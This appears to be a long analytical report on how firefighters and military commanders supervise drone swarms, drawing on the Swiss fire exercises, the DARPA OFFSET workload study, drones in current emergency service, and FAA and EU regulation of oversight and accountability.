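Gale and colleagues similarly found that participants hesitated before sending instructions to the swarm. One with flying experience explained that he had learned in the military to "double check everything". Several suggested a go/no-go indicator, which Gale and colleagues think could reduce the hesitation. That would help if the indicator showed what had been checked, such as battery life and closed airspace. A plain green light would only shorten the pause, and the person may be using that time to do the thinking that makes their approval worthwhile.

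The same participants had to reroute a drone around a temporary flight restriction. The display offered three plans and showed how long each would take, how much of the goal it would complete and how much battery would be left at the end. Some chose to complete more of the goal, while others saved the battery for later. Gale and colleagues concluded that responders need a clear briefing on priorities before the mission. Without one, two competent operators could run the same swarm in quite different ways, and the commander might not find out until after the search.

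### Two exercises in Switzerland

Li, Katsiuba and colleagues (2024), in *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones*, added drones to regular fire exercises. In autumn 2022, two volunteer fire departments in Swiss towns dealt with a staged building fire and a staged forest fire. Ninety-five people took part: 67 firefighters and commanders, 22 bystanders and six people playing victims. The exercises were compulsory for the firefighters, who had heard little about the drones beforehand.

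The drones took off from a base about 1,500 metres away, one minute after the alarm. The volunteers needed another 15 to 20 minutes to reach the scene. A larger drone provided the overview, spoke to people through a loudspeaker and pointed things out with a spotlight. A smaller one searched the building or the forest for victims. A drone officer stood beside each commander, watched the video and messages on a handheld screen, and told the commander what mattered.

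People hidden behind a curtain controlled the drones, while the participants thought the drones were flying themselves. This method, known as Wizard of Oz, kept everyone safe and let the researchers study reactions to more autonomy than the drones had.

Participants most often praised the time saved. One exercise commander said the commander could assign tasks before arriving. A drone officer said the information came fast enough to direct the rescuers, and a firefighter credited the drones with finding at least one person relatively quickly. Li and colleagues say the drones could arrive 5 to 10 minutes before the firefighters, a smaller lead than the take-off and travel times suggest. A full-time crew that leaves its station immediately would gain less than volunteers who first have to leave home or work. Nobody repeated the exercises without drones, so it is unclear how much sooner the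 crews found the victims than they would have without them.

### Lights, loudspeakers and overload

The spotlight was the most popular feature. Rescuers could walk towards it, whereas one bystander noted that a mark on a map may leave you unsure whether the place is "a few trees further back". It also stayed visible until the crew arrived, so nobody had to remember a message while doing something else.

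Spoken messages from drones helped to move uninjured people out of danger, but when two groups stood close together, it was briefly unclear which one the drone was addressing. One bystander pointed out that an order to walk along the fence could make both groups meet in the middle. Bystanders wanted to know more about the fire before they followed a drone's instructions, but the commander at the building fire wanted to tell them less, for fear of causing panic.

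The main problem for the firefighters was the amount of information. One participant complained that the radio "was going non-stop". Others disliked messages that they had to deal with immediately, because these took up memory during an emergency. At the building fire, the drone officer needed to pick out the crucial messages quickly under pressure and go back to them later. The researchers then changed the message box to show messages in order of time and highlight the essential ones. At the forest fire, users approved of the pop-up that appeared when a drone detected a victim, and asked for a way to rewind and enlarge the video. But that was a different fire with a different drone officer, so their approval does not show that the changes solved the overload.

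All this happened with only two drones. The hidden pilots could presumably tell a rock from a person, which would have spared the drone officers many of the false alerts a real detector produces. With forty drones and an automatic detector, the overload would probably be much worse.

### The drone officer

The drone officer is the most practical answer to overload that came out of these trials. The commander at the building fire wanted someone beside him to handle the video and messages. Participants thought this person should know both drones and firefighting, partly because thermal images take skill to interpret.

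In an invented example, two drones send 20 messages in ten minutes, and each message takes 15 seconds to deal with. A commander without help would spend five of those ten minutes on the drones. If a drone officer passes on only four messages, the commander spends one minute on them and has four more minutes for the crews and the fire. However, the commander now relies on the officer's judgement about the other 16 messages. An officer concentrating on casualties might not pass on a message about a locked gate on the crews' way out.

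A commander can ask a drone officer what is missing from a report, just as they can ask a sector commander, but will only ask if something seems wrong. If the drone officer doesn't mention a gully, that may mean that nobody is there or that the team could not see under the trees. One Swiss firefighter worried about this, and imagined people saying that "the drone went looking and it didn't find anything. It's fine."

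The officer's filter would be safer if the officer reported the ground that the drones could not see as routinely as the people they found. The commander should also tell the officer which decision comes next, because the locked gate becomes important once the commander is considering sending a crew that way.

The drone officers' job looked easier in the trials than it would be in service, because hidden pilots looked after the aircraft and the officers only had to follow the pictures and brief the commander. In South Bend, the technical operator was responsible for the aircraft. Someone who tried to do both jobs would have to choose, as the South Bend firefighters did, between attending to the victim on the video and the drone that had flown off the screen. A large group of drones therefore probably needs two people, unless software can handle nearly all the flying, and a small volunteer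 department may struggle to find even one on a weekday afternoon.

Li and colleagues suggest that the commander may eventually take over this role as drones become a normal part of training. That would remove the extra filter but bring back the overload that led commanders to ask for help. Training alone does not give commanders more time to read messages, so merging the two jobs makes sense only if the drones send very few.

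### Should everyone get the picture?

Commanders and firefighters in the Swiss trials also thought information could go to the whole team instead of only to the commander. The commander at the building fire suggested helmets that would show crews thermal images and other drone data before they went in. He saw this partly as a way to reduce the pressure on himself.

Sharing the picture with crews can strengthen command because they can see the reason for an order, which the crew at Mann Gulch could not. Less information is also lost when it does not have to pass through several people.

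But a crew that sees a casualty on a helmet display may set off without waiting for an order. If two crews do this, one may leave a hose that was protecting a third, and the commander's plan no longer matches where people are. Sharing would also send a false detection to everybody at once and add to the time spent reading. The 20 messages that took one drone officer five minutes to read would take six crew leaders a total of half an hour, while some of them are working in smoke.

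The South Bend firefighters suggested a more selective approach, in which the system would automatically send the location of a sighting to the rescue boat once a firefighter had confirmed it. The report would go straight to the people who had to act on it, without adding to the radio traffic. For casualties at a fire, this seems better than either sending everything to everyone or passing everything through the commander. Warnings about a crew's own safety, however, should not wait for confirmation. If a drone sees fire crossing the track, the crew on the track should hear at once, because turning back unnecessarily usually does much less harm than turning back too late. The commander should get the same warning and should still decide where the crew goes next.

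### Drones that suggest and people who agree

Many of the Swiss participants preferred drones that suggest options and leave the final decision to a person. Firefighters doubted that machines should make moral choices during a rescue, because machines lack empathy. Higher-ranking participants were more open to the idea and thought a machine might weigh many factors quickly and make fewer mistakes than people.

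One exercise commander described how this could work. The department had a folder for forest fires, with water points and other locations marked in advance. A drone with access to the folder could recommend the best location, and the commander would answer, "Yeah, that's fine." This is a sensible use of information the department already has. But the commander in this example never rejects a suggestion, and someone who approved everything without thinking would give the same answer. To tell the difference, researchers would have to include a bad suggestion, such as a water point on the wrong side of the fire, and see whether the commander rejected it.

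### Larger groups in the air

Some later work has flown more drones, mainly to test the technology. *3D Characterization of Smoke Plume Dispersion Using Multi-View Drone Swarm* (2025) describes a field test in which one drone hovered above a smoke plume while four others circled it, taking pictures for a 3D model. A person launched the first drone by hand, and it moved into position by itself once it had detected smoke. Each circuit took about 32 seconds, and the system flew stably for two minutes and 20 seconds. A model like this could help a commander judge where smoke is drifting, but the test flights were too short to follow a fire for long.

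DroneResponse has also been demonstrated outdoors. *Interactive Human-Drone Partnerships in Emergency Response Scenarios*, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer's summary of the project's work from 2019 to 2025, describes a public demonstration in which a swarm carried out searches and recognised people from the air. The summary concentrates on what the drones can do, such as avoiding collisions and choosing which parts of a scene to search first, and includes no measurements of how commanders used the results.

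### What interviews cannot show

Interviews can reveal what people noticed, what worried them and what they would accept, but they are a poor way to learn what people missed, because a commander who never heard about a message cannot mention it afterwards. Only half of Li and colleagues' 50 interviews were with fire service personnel, and just one of the two commanders in charge was interviewed. Four of the other interviews were with exercise commanders, who had planned the events and did not direct the response. The trials therefore give better evidence of how firefighters and bystanders felt about drones than of how drones changed command.

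Participants gave their opinions of autonomous drones after watching drones flown by hidden pilots. If the pilots handled surprises better than software would, the participants may have become too confident in such drones. It was also their first exercise with this system. The commander at the building fire said he would want to practise with a drone about ten times before taking it to a real incident, and his view of the drone officer might change by the tenth.

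A future trial could answer some of these questions without more interviews. The organisers could record the drones' video, the messages on the drone officer's screen, what the officer told the commander and the orders that followed, all on one timeline. They could then count the useful observations lost at each step and measure how long the others took to reach a crew. They could also hide a volunteer where the drones were unlikely to see anyone, to find out whether the commander learned that nobody had properly searched that spot.

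## One commander and about 100 vehicles: the OFFSET field exercise

In the Swiss trials, two drones sent firefighters more messages than they could comfortably handle. In November 2021, one person at a time directed about 90 real drones and ground robots, along with simulated ones, in a mock town at Fort Campbell, Tennessee. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured that person's workload in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their paper is the most detailed record available of how hard it is to command a real swarm this size.

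The paper answers the question in its title with "Yes!" Its data show that two experts with a support team could usually assign tasks without becoming overloaded. The study did not measure how well either expert understood what the swarm was doing.

The exercise was the last in OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The programme began in 2017 and aimed to let small infantry units use swarms in cities, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021) gives the goal as upwards of 250 drones. Two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, each built a swarm. Adams, Hamell and Walker were on Raytheon's team, so they were assessing a system they had helped to create.

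### Printed markers instead of people

The town was about 300 metres across and had some 45 buildings. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise from the Northrop Grumman team's side. The organisers had put up 1,901 printed markers, similar to QR codes, each representing something such as a civilian, an enemy, a bomb, a medic or a piece of intelligence. Some had a Bluetooth transmitter that could disable a passing vehicle. A disabled ground robot had to drive to a medic marker, while a disabled drone flew back to the launch area.

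The swarm first had to gather information, then locate an important target and finally secure it. A vehicle's camera only had to read a marker's code, and the software looked up what it stood for. The markers were flat and had a pattern designed for cameras, so they were much easier to recognise than a muddy walker under trees. The commanders at Fort Campbell were therefore largely spared the problem in the hillside example, where each minute's false alerts took 91 seconds to handle. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system looking for real objects would make more mistakes or would have to show how confident it was, and that either could add to the commander's workload.

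### Orders from inside a headset

The swarm commander, as the project called the person in charge, worked in an upstairs room of a concrete-block building and wore a virtual-reality headset. The headset showed a 3D model of the town with icons for the vehicles and the markers they had found. The commander could hear the drones take off but could not see them or the town directly.

The commander had no live video either. The team had tried it in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, the radio network could not carry much video and vehicles often lost contact. Inside buildings, vehicles had no contact at all. The commander worked entirely from fused data. The software showed only the markers it rated most relevant, but the commander could choose to see them all.

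Most orders went to groups. The commander could point at a building and order the swarm to survey it, and a program called the dispatcher would choose suitable drones nearby. The drones planned their own routes, and when one ran low on battery, another could take over its task. The team also prepared mission plans containing many tasks, and the commander could start a set of these tasks with one button. Since one order could reach dozens of vehicles, the usual fan-out formulas do not apply.

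The work became much harder when the commander had to choose vehicles one by one. In some shifts, real and simulated drones operated together, and the dispatcher did not reliably keep them apart. One commander had to pick out only the simulated drones, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one and endanger the safety crew. The commander described feeling "red lined" when the dispatcher could not be trusted to choose. A fire service could face a similar problem if some drones had to stay on the ground while people changed their batteries.

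### A workload score every five seconds

The commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Software used these signals to estimate cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload. The researchers had trained the software on an earlier laboratory task in which one person supervised a single simulated aircraft.

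Measuring the fifth kind, visual workload, required an eye tracker, which did not fit with the headset, so the researchers used an average from a model of the laboratory task instead. They then combined all five into a score from 0 to 100, counting 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate their own workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

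The team recorded 12 shifts, shared between two commanders. Four of them took place on a rainy day in a hotel conference room, with only simulated vehicles. In all, the researchers got 12,181 usable estimates, or about 17 hours' worth. Of these, 377 were above the overload line, which is 3.1 per cent, or about 31 minutes. (The paper gives 3.19 per cent because it divides by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total.)

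| Shift | Vehicles available | Usable estimates | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00, in the hotel | 26 simulated | 761 | 9.5% |
| 14 November, 08:00 | About 90 real, plus simulated | 2,217 | 0.5% |
| 16 November, 10:00, with visitors | 91 real, later 30 simulated as well | 1,648 | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00, in high wind | Up to 81 real and 125 simulated, at different times | 1,250 | 6.1% |
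| 18 November, 13:30, with two commanders | 140 real, 50 simulated | 1,046 | None |
| All 12 recorded shifts | | 12,181 | 3.1% |

Overload did not rise steadily with the number of vehicles. The highest share of overload came at the hotel, where the commander controlled 26 simulated vehicles and faced no wind, cold or danger. The shifts differed in too many ways for a fair comparison, but the results suggest that the commander's tasks mattered more than the number of vehicles.

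The table also shows that in the recorded shifts with a single commander, the total passed 100 only when the team counted simulated vehicles, so "100 robots" is generous. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* says that the project deployed up to 250 vehicles simultaneously, but *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) gives 250 as the number the system was designed to handle. Directing about 90 real vehicles would still be a considerable achievement.

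### The day the visitors came

Adams and colleagues examined 16 November most closely. DARPA had invited visitors to watch from 10:00 until about 10:35. For that half hour, the team aimed to launch every working vehicle at once and keep as many as possible moving.

The commander started the mission plan at 10:00, and many vehicles soon blocked one another's way. Normally the commander would have waited for them to clear the jam on their own, but with visitors watching, the commander began writing new orders within minutes to get the swarm moving. The workload score rose to a peak of 70 at 10:07, when the commander was trying to find out which drones were still blocked and whether those flying back had finished their tasks or had been disabled.

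At about 10:15, a team member walked through the launch area to revive the disabled drones while others changed batteries. The score rose again as the commander prepared the next set of orders. Preparing an order typically raised the score, which dropped once the order was sent.

During the visit, 70 of 432 estimates (16.2 per cent) were above the overload line, and the longest unbroken spell lasted two minutes and ten seconds. The share fell to 4.7 per cent after the visitors left. But the longest spell of the shift, three minutes and 35 seconds, began at 10:43, after they had gone. The commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. This spell accounted for about three quarters of the overload after the visit.

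An even longer spell, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated vehicles. In both cases the commander was trying to diagnose a failure or get the system working again. A fire service that tested a swarm only on days when everything worked would probably underestimate how much attention the swarm needs.

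### How far to trust the score

The missing visual measurement is the most serious weakness in the workload score, because the commander's job is mostly visual. One commander thought visual demands contributed more to their workload than anything else. The researchers used an average instead, so the commander's estimated visual workload was the same when searching the display for lost vehicles as when waiting for a restart.

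The effect could be large. If the five kinds of workload count about equally, a visual workload 30 points above the average would add six points to the total. That would have pushed the average score during the visit, 54.9, over the overload line. In quiet periods, the error would instead make the score too high. The researchers found no underload, even when a commander was only waiting, but the filled-in values made a very low score less likely.

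Stress may have made some workload scores too high. Adams and colleagues think it raised the commanders' heart and breathing rates, which the software then counted as physical effort. On 16 November, the cognitive and auditory estimates were almost the same at 10:30 and 10:43, but the physical estimate rose from 25 to 63, which seems to explain most of the increase in the overall score from 52 to 61. At 10:43 the commander's own workload rating was the second lowest of the shift. The commander may not have noticed the overload, or the high score may have been mostly due to stress.

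The equipment caused further problems. Speech data were missing for half of the recorded shifts. Noise was one of only three signals used in the cognitive estimate, but the noise meter kept failing, and the researchers replaced the lost readings with random values around the average.

The scores generally rose when the commanders had more to do, so they are useful for finding the difficult moments in a shift. The 3.1 per cent figure is much less reliable, because a slightly different way of filling in the gaps could change it a lot.

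### The people around the commander

Only the commander gave orders to the swarm, but many others kept it running. They laid out the vehicles, changed batteries, revived disabled drones, ran the dispatcher and watched for danger. The experimenter passed on messages so that the commander could keep the headset on. One commander found it especially tiring when a colleague kept "rapidly switching between asking for info vs. asking for new tasking".

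Some of those messages were instructions. Another team member was responsible for choosing which parts of the plan to launch and which tasks to order, such as surveying a particular building. The swarm commander was therefore closer to an operator, and the workload scores leave out much of the work of deciding what the swarm should do.

The Northrop Grumman team explicitly split the work between a swarm commander, who decided what to do next, and a swarm operator, who used a laptop and mouse to turn those decisions into orders. The operator controlled 174 vehicles at once, the largest number Taranta and colleagues report. A health engineer, a field operations officer and eight or nine support staff worked with them, so the team had about 14 vehicles per person. Automation could reduce that staff. One company at the exercise showed a carrier that can launch, recover and charge up to 80 drones.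 Until such equipment is common, a fire service should budget for the whole team.

On 18 November, Raytheon's two commanders tried sharing the work by each taking half of their area. One thought this lowered their workload, but the other thought it raised theirs, because they had to tell their partner what they were doing and work out which of them had caused something near the boundary. The researchers measured only the first commander's workload, which never reached overload. The radio network also failed repeatedly that afternoon, so the result is weak evidence of how well two people can share a swarm.

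### Expert users in real conditions

Both commanders had been on the project since October 2017, had helped develop the system and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Adams and colleagues reasonably argue that a system this complex needs trained users and that an exercise on this scale had to rely on team members.

But these commanders could also repair the system. On 17 November, the display failed to show an order, and the commander fixed the fault during the mission. Later the vehicles' positions stopped updating, and the same commander restored the updates by changing a communication port. A well-trained firefighter would probably have had to call an engineer. Having developers in command also makes the tracing condition easier to meet, since they knew the system's limits and were there when it failed. A service that buys a finished product may have nobody with that knowledge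 at the scene.

The study's main strength is its realism. The team spent an average of 13.5 hours a day at the site. Their tent had no climate control, and temperatures were below freezing on some days. Wind gusts reached 28 miles an hour on 17 November, and vehicles broke down in ways no laboratory would have planned. In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says overload lasted only three to five minutes at a time, and the commanders told her they never felt unable to continue. She calls the results a first step, not a final solution.

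Short spells of overload are less exhausting than long ones, but whether they are safe depends on what happens during them. On the hillside, a rescue crew would have about ten minutes to spare. A commander who missed the first report of the walker during a four-minute spell of overload would lose almost half of that time.

### Completed missions and control

Adams and colleagues say that the commanders successfully completed their missions, but they do not define success or list what each shift achieved. On 17 November, network faults kept nearly all the real vehicles on the ground for the first hour and a half. Soon after the main launch, drones of one older model began falling from the sky. The commander spent the rest of the shift trying to get ground robots to a building. On the visitors' day, the main goal was to keep vehicles moving, which a swarm could do without finding any markers.

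The paper is good evidence that the workload was tolerable, but it cannot show that the commanders had meaningful control because it does not measure their situation awareness, how many markers they overlooked or whether their decisions were right.

Adams reports that starting a mission plan hardly changed the commander's workload, because it only took the press of a button. Yet that button sent out dozens of vehicles, and one commander said that a single mistake then could have "very negative consequences". When new information came in, the commander had no practical way to change the plan's structure from inside the headset and had to write separate orders instead. Starting a plan was thus one of the commander's easiest actions, though it had the greatest effect on the swarm. A low workload score at that moment would not show whether the plan still made sense.

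One commander also described giving orders when the vehicles' positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, long enough for a drone flying at ten metres a second to cross the whole town. "We were flying blind," the commander said. The display made the delay obvious, but if it hadn't, the commander might have felt calm and in control while sending drones to the wrong places.

The Northrop Grumman team's results raise the same problem. In one run with 100 vehicles, the organisers' software recorded about 600 detected markers in the first 20 minutes, or one every two seconds. At 15 seconds each, a person would need two and a half hours to look at them all. Taranta and colleagues do not report how many of these the commander knew about. They write that the operator kept "sufficient situation awareness", but they report no measurement of it and leave a full user study for later.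 They attribute most of the difficulties to faulty hardware and insufficient automation, which they do not expect in normal use. It is hard to assume the same at a fire, where there is smoke, heat and poor radio reception.

### Later evidence

No later exercise with a real swarm of this size seems to have produced comparable published data on its commander. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) presents baseline results on workload and situation awareness for pilots at the drone delivery company Wing, but delivering parcels differs greatly from searching a town or a hillside.

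The 2026 experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Hunt and colleagues used simulated drones, and far fewer of them. Xu and colleagues tested how well pilots knew the drones' status, which the Fort Campbell study did not, and found that pilots knew less with 10 drones than with 5. Those pilots had far less practice than the OFFSET commanders and managed drones individually, so the OFFSET commanders might have done much better.

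Adams and colleagues could have found this out on the rainy day in the hotel by pausing the mission a few times and asking how many vehicles were still working. Every vehicle was simulated that day, so a pause would have endangered nobody. The commander was struggling to answer the same question at 10:43 on 16 November.

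## Sensing drones in service and the rules on supervising them

The drone teams that emergency services were using or buying in late 2026 were much smaller than the swarm at Fort Campbell. Some consist of one drone with its own crew, and in others one pilot supervises several drones. Neither is a swarm unless the machines or their shared software also divide up the work. News reports often fail to distinguish these arrangements, although each leaves different decisions to people.

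### Single drones over wildfires

US federal agencies already use drones to map wildfires, find hot spots and light controlled burns, according to *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* (Hossain, 2026). At the Timber Fire near Big Sur, California, in August 2026, specialists launched a drone to look for hot spots.

A crew flying a single drone doesn't have to divide its attention among forty machines, but the commander still has to know what the camera could have missed. Otherwise, the commander may take a report of no hot spots as proof that the ground is cold.

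That knowledge may belong to an outside company. *Overwatch Aero Awarded Department of the Interior Contract* (sUAS News, 2026) announces a contract for emergency fire flights across the 48 contiguous states, with drones that the contractor owns and operates. The people who know the sensor best would work for the contractor, while the incident commander works for a public agency. To meet the tracing condition at the scene, such a contract should require the drone crew to tell the commander about the sensor's limits in that day's conditions.

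### One pilot with several drones

Some police and fire departments send a drone to an emergency call ahead of their crews. The drone often launches from a docking station, and its pilot may be many miles away. Skydio's *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* describes software that lets one pilot operate up to four such drones. (BVLOS, "beyond visual line of sight", means that the pilot cannot see the drone directly.) In *Scaling DFR*, a March 2026 webinar, Skydio said that the feature was live and rolling out to agencies.

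The main attraction of having one pilot supervise several drones is staffing, since a busy programme would otherwise need a dedicated pilot for every dock, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). But few agencies had permission to fly this way. A later DroneXL article (2026) reports that 14 had multi-drone waivers in March, and notes that a waiver gives legal clearance but does not show that a programme has started.

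Four drones may be a modest number compared with those in the fan-out experiments, but those experiments gave the operator one mission, while Skydio also promotes the system for overlapping calls. Four drones over one fire share the same wind, crews and commander. If they go to four different calls, the pilot has to track four situations, and four incident commanders may want an answer at once. A limit on the number of drones applies equally to both cases.

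Fleet sizes can also overstate how many drones a pilot supervises at once. Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver* reports that Sunflower Labs, a maker of private security drones, received permission for one pilot to fly up to six at once. The company says this can support at least 18 installed systems per pilot. Each drone flies for up to eight hours a day, so 18 drones taking turns can keep six in the air around the clock.

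### Five firefighting drones

The Californian company Seneca makes drones that drop foam or water on small fires. In October 2026 the San Bernardino County Fire Protection District ordered five of them, with a ground station and software to coordinate their flights, as Ryan (2026) reports in *California Fire Department Orders Autonomous Firefighting Drones*. They should arrive in the first half of 2027. The order shows how a fire service might put one person in charge of five aircraft, although these drones are not a sensing swarm.

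Crews in Aspen, Colorado, were training with Seneca's firefighting drones in November, but Zander (2026), in *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones*, described the drones' effectiveness as still to be determined. The Tom's Hardware headline *California county deploys autonomous firefighting drones with 500-gallon foam payload* makes it sound as though that county's drones are already at work.

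TechSpot's *Fire departments are testing autonomous drones that fight wildfires* (2026) describes drones that firefighters direct through an app. Firefighters send the drones a GPS position and mark areas to avoid, but do not steer them. The drones make their drops on the fire one after another and return to base, where a technician refills them and changes their batteries. Once crews reach the fire, they decide whether it needs more drops.

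Control here comes mostly from limits set in advance. The drones can make their first drops before any firefighter has seen the place, so the pilot depends on cameras and the caller's report. The model Seneca demonstrated in San Bernardino in December 2025 used thermal imaging and automated targeting. A buyer would need to know whether a person confirms each target, and whether the pilot can stop one drone while the other four continue.

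A pilot may have little time for checking before launch. Seneca claims a response within five to ten minutes. At the average speed of 30 miles an hour reported by TechSpot, a drone takes ten minutes to reach a fire five miles away, so it would have to launch immediately to meet that target. The fire chief says the goal is to stop 90 per cent of fires before they exceed ten square feet. Ryan notes that the department has released no operational results showing whether the fleet can do this.

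Most FleetScape pilots also considered five drones realistic, but their simulation included no helicopters. San Bernardino's announcement did not explain how its drones would coordinate with crewed firefighting aircraft. At a large fire, that coordination could take more of the pilot's attention than the drones do.

### One drone per pilot, with exceptions

Part 107, the basic American rule for small drones, allows a person to fly only one drone at a time. PocketLaw's *§ 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* reproduces the text, which also bars anyone from acting as a visual observer for more than one at once. Rupprecht Law quotes Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance that automation does not lift the limit. An operator who wants one pilot to fly several drones at once needs a waiver, as the FAA's *Part 107 Waivers* explains.

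Public agencies can use a different set of rules, Part 91, and the FAA offers emergency services a faster waiver under it. According to DroneXL, that waiver also assumes one pilot per drone. Volunteer fire departments and nonprofit rescue teams, which often have the fewest people to spare, usually don't qualify as operators of public aircraft, so they have to apply under Part 107.

The FAA has let one pilot fly several drones at once in some delivery and farming operations, but Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* reports that the agency still reviews public safety requests case by case. Its priority is to protect other aircraft and people on the ground. That is sensible for an aviation regulator, but a review on that basis doesn't establish whether the pilot would notice a walker on one of the screens.

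### The proposed rule

In August 2025, the FAA published Part 108, a proposed rule for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. The White House was still reviewing it on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline for a final version, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The details could still change.

The proposal creates the job of flight coordinator, who oversees the aircraft directly and intervenes if necessary to keep them safe. It doesn't set a single maximum number of drones for all coordinators. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, summarises the limit as the number of aircraft the coordinator can manage safely in both normal and emergency conditions. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* adds that the agency would assess case by case any plans to fly several drones.

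An operator can supervise far fewer drones when emergencies are taken into account. Suppose an operator has five of the drones from the earlier fan-out example, which can each work alone for 60 seconds, and one loses its GPS position and needs two minutes of undivided attention. The other four will be waiting for help before the operator has finished. An operator could therefore pass a test with five drones when nothing goes wrong and still have too many when one fails.

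Even so, the word "safely" refers to flight. If the four waiting drones hover out of everyone's way, the coordinator has arguably met the requirement, even though most of the search has stopped. A fire service would need a second, probably lower, limit based on how many drones one person can use to find people.

The proposal caps the number of drones each organisation can fly at once. DRONELIFE (2025) reports that an organisation with a permit could fly up to 100 delivery drones, or 25 drones for surveying or for government work of "civic interest", which includes public safety. A fire service flying 25 drones would be within its cap whether it had one coordinator or ten, so the separate limit on each coordinator would have to prevent one person from supervising all 25.

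### Training and the duty to step in

Under the proposal, the people who oversee flights would no longer need a pilot's certificate. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the organisation operating the drones would take over responsibility for training. For higher-risk operations, an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and for making sure staff know their jobs.

The proposal could be fairer to the person at the controls. If a company or fire service assigns someone too many drones, investigators would have a reason to examine that decision, which may keep the coordinator from being blamed for a failure they had little control over. A service could also design its training around real searches instead of a general pilot's exam.

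But the training topics Nilsson lists are mostly about flying, such as regulations, speed, altitude, equipment and operating over people. An organisation could cover all of them without teaching how often the detector misses someone under trees. Fire services would have to add that themselves, along with practice at recognising when an operator has too much to do.

The coordinator also needs a warning early enough to carry out the duty to intervene. The proposal would require drones to give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to drones in some circumstances, but not, for example, when arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026. Ryan reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, later found gaps in the FAA's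 planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. Over a wildfire, where helicopters fly low and may land in fields, the commander should not assume that the software will keep drones and helicopters apart.

### European rules and the AI Act

The EU has no single limit on how many drones a firefighter may supervise. Its basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, excludes aircraft while they are firefighting or carrying out search and rescue for a public authority, although a country can choose to apply parts of it. The limit therefore depends largely on national rules.

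The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates some of the decisions that follow a search. It classes certain systems as high-risk, including software that sorts emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets dispatch priorities, and systems that triage emergency patients. The list does not mention search drones. On a plain reading, these categories exclude a drone that marks a warm shape on a map, but they probably include software that uses the markers to decide which casualty a crew should reach first.

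A ranked list of alerts is harder to classify. The Act exempts some software that only prepares for a human decision and does not materially influence the outcome, and a manufacturer could argue that ranking fits this description. The argument is weak when alerts arrive faster than the operator can check them, because the operator may never make a decision about the people pictured in the lowest-ranked alerts.

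Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand each system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject an output and stop the system safely. The systems must also log events automatically. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the systems on this list. A service that buys dispatch or triage software therefore needs to confirm which date applies. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

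### Responsibility settled before take-off

The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), an analysis of drone warfare in Ukraine, argues that engineers and commanders decide long before the flight when several uncertain readings should count as one sighting, because they choose the rule by which a swarm combines its machines' readings. That choice also determines where an investigator can later place responsibility. Neither a limit on drones nor a stop button determines who made the decision.

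The article describes groups that act only when every drone's own threshold is met, groups that need enough members to succeed, and groups that follow a leader. It relies on other analysts' accounts of the war and does not follow the investigation of any particular strike. But its central point is about design and applies equally to a search.

Suppose three drones pass the warm shape by the track, and each counts it as a person at a score of 0.7 or higher. Two have a clear view and score it 0.8 and 0.75. The third films through branches and scores it 0.3.

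| Rule set before the flight | Result | What an inquiry would need to ask |
|---|---|---|
| All three drones must reach 0.7 | No alert | Who allowed one blocked view to outweigh two detections? |
| Two of the three must reach 0.7 | Alert | If it was a boulder, who judged that two drones were unlikely to make the same mistake? |
| The lead drone decides, and it is the one behind the branches | No alert | Who chose the leader, and did they know that its view could be blocked? |

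Every drone works as designed in all three cases. If no alert appears, the operator makes no decision about the walker that anyone could examine afterwards. Whoever chose or approved the rule made the relevant decision, perhaps months earlier and without this hillside in mind. A fire service should therefore record who approved the rule and what they knew about its weaknesses, and tell the incident commander which rule is in use.

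### What flight records would miss

The Lieber Institute article recommends logs that show when sensors agreed, what probability the system assigned to its conclusion, what led to that conclusion and whether it changed. From such a log, an inquiry could learn that two drones had detected the walker and the rule had discarded their reports. The article also warns that a log cannot prove that the sensors' readings were true. If the trees had hidden the walker from all three drones, their records would agree but be wrong.

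The proposed American rule would require much simpler records. According to the FAA, operators would keep each flight's date, time, duration, purpose and path, and the names of the people assigned to it. They would also record mechanical problems, maintenance and training. From these records, an investigator could establish that a drone crossed the gully at 4.10 pm and who was supervising it, but not which video was on the screen, how many alerts were waiting or what the operator told the commander.

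The FAA's proposed rules on incident reports have the same gap. Operators would have to report events such as unplanned landings, loss of control or communication, security breaches that cause a loss of control, and property damage of more than $500. But if an operator overlooked a walker on one screen while checking a picture of a rock on another, and every drone landed on schedule, nothing on the list would clearly require a report.

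Suppose a service completes 200 missions with four drones per pilot and has no reportable incidents. That record would be useful evidence that one pilot can keep four drones from crashing, but little evidence that the pilots noticed what the drones filmed, because the service could have missed several people in the footage without creating a report.

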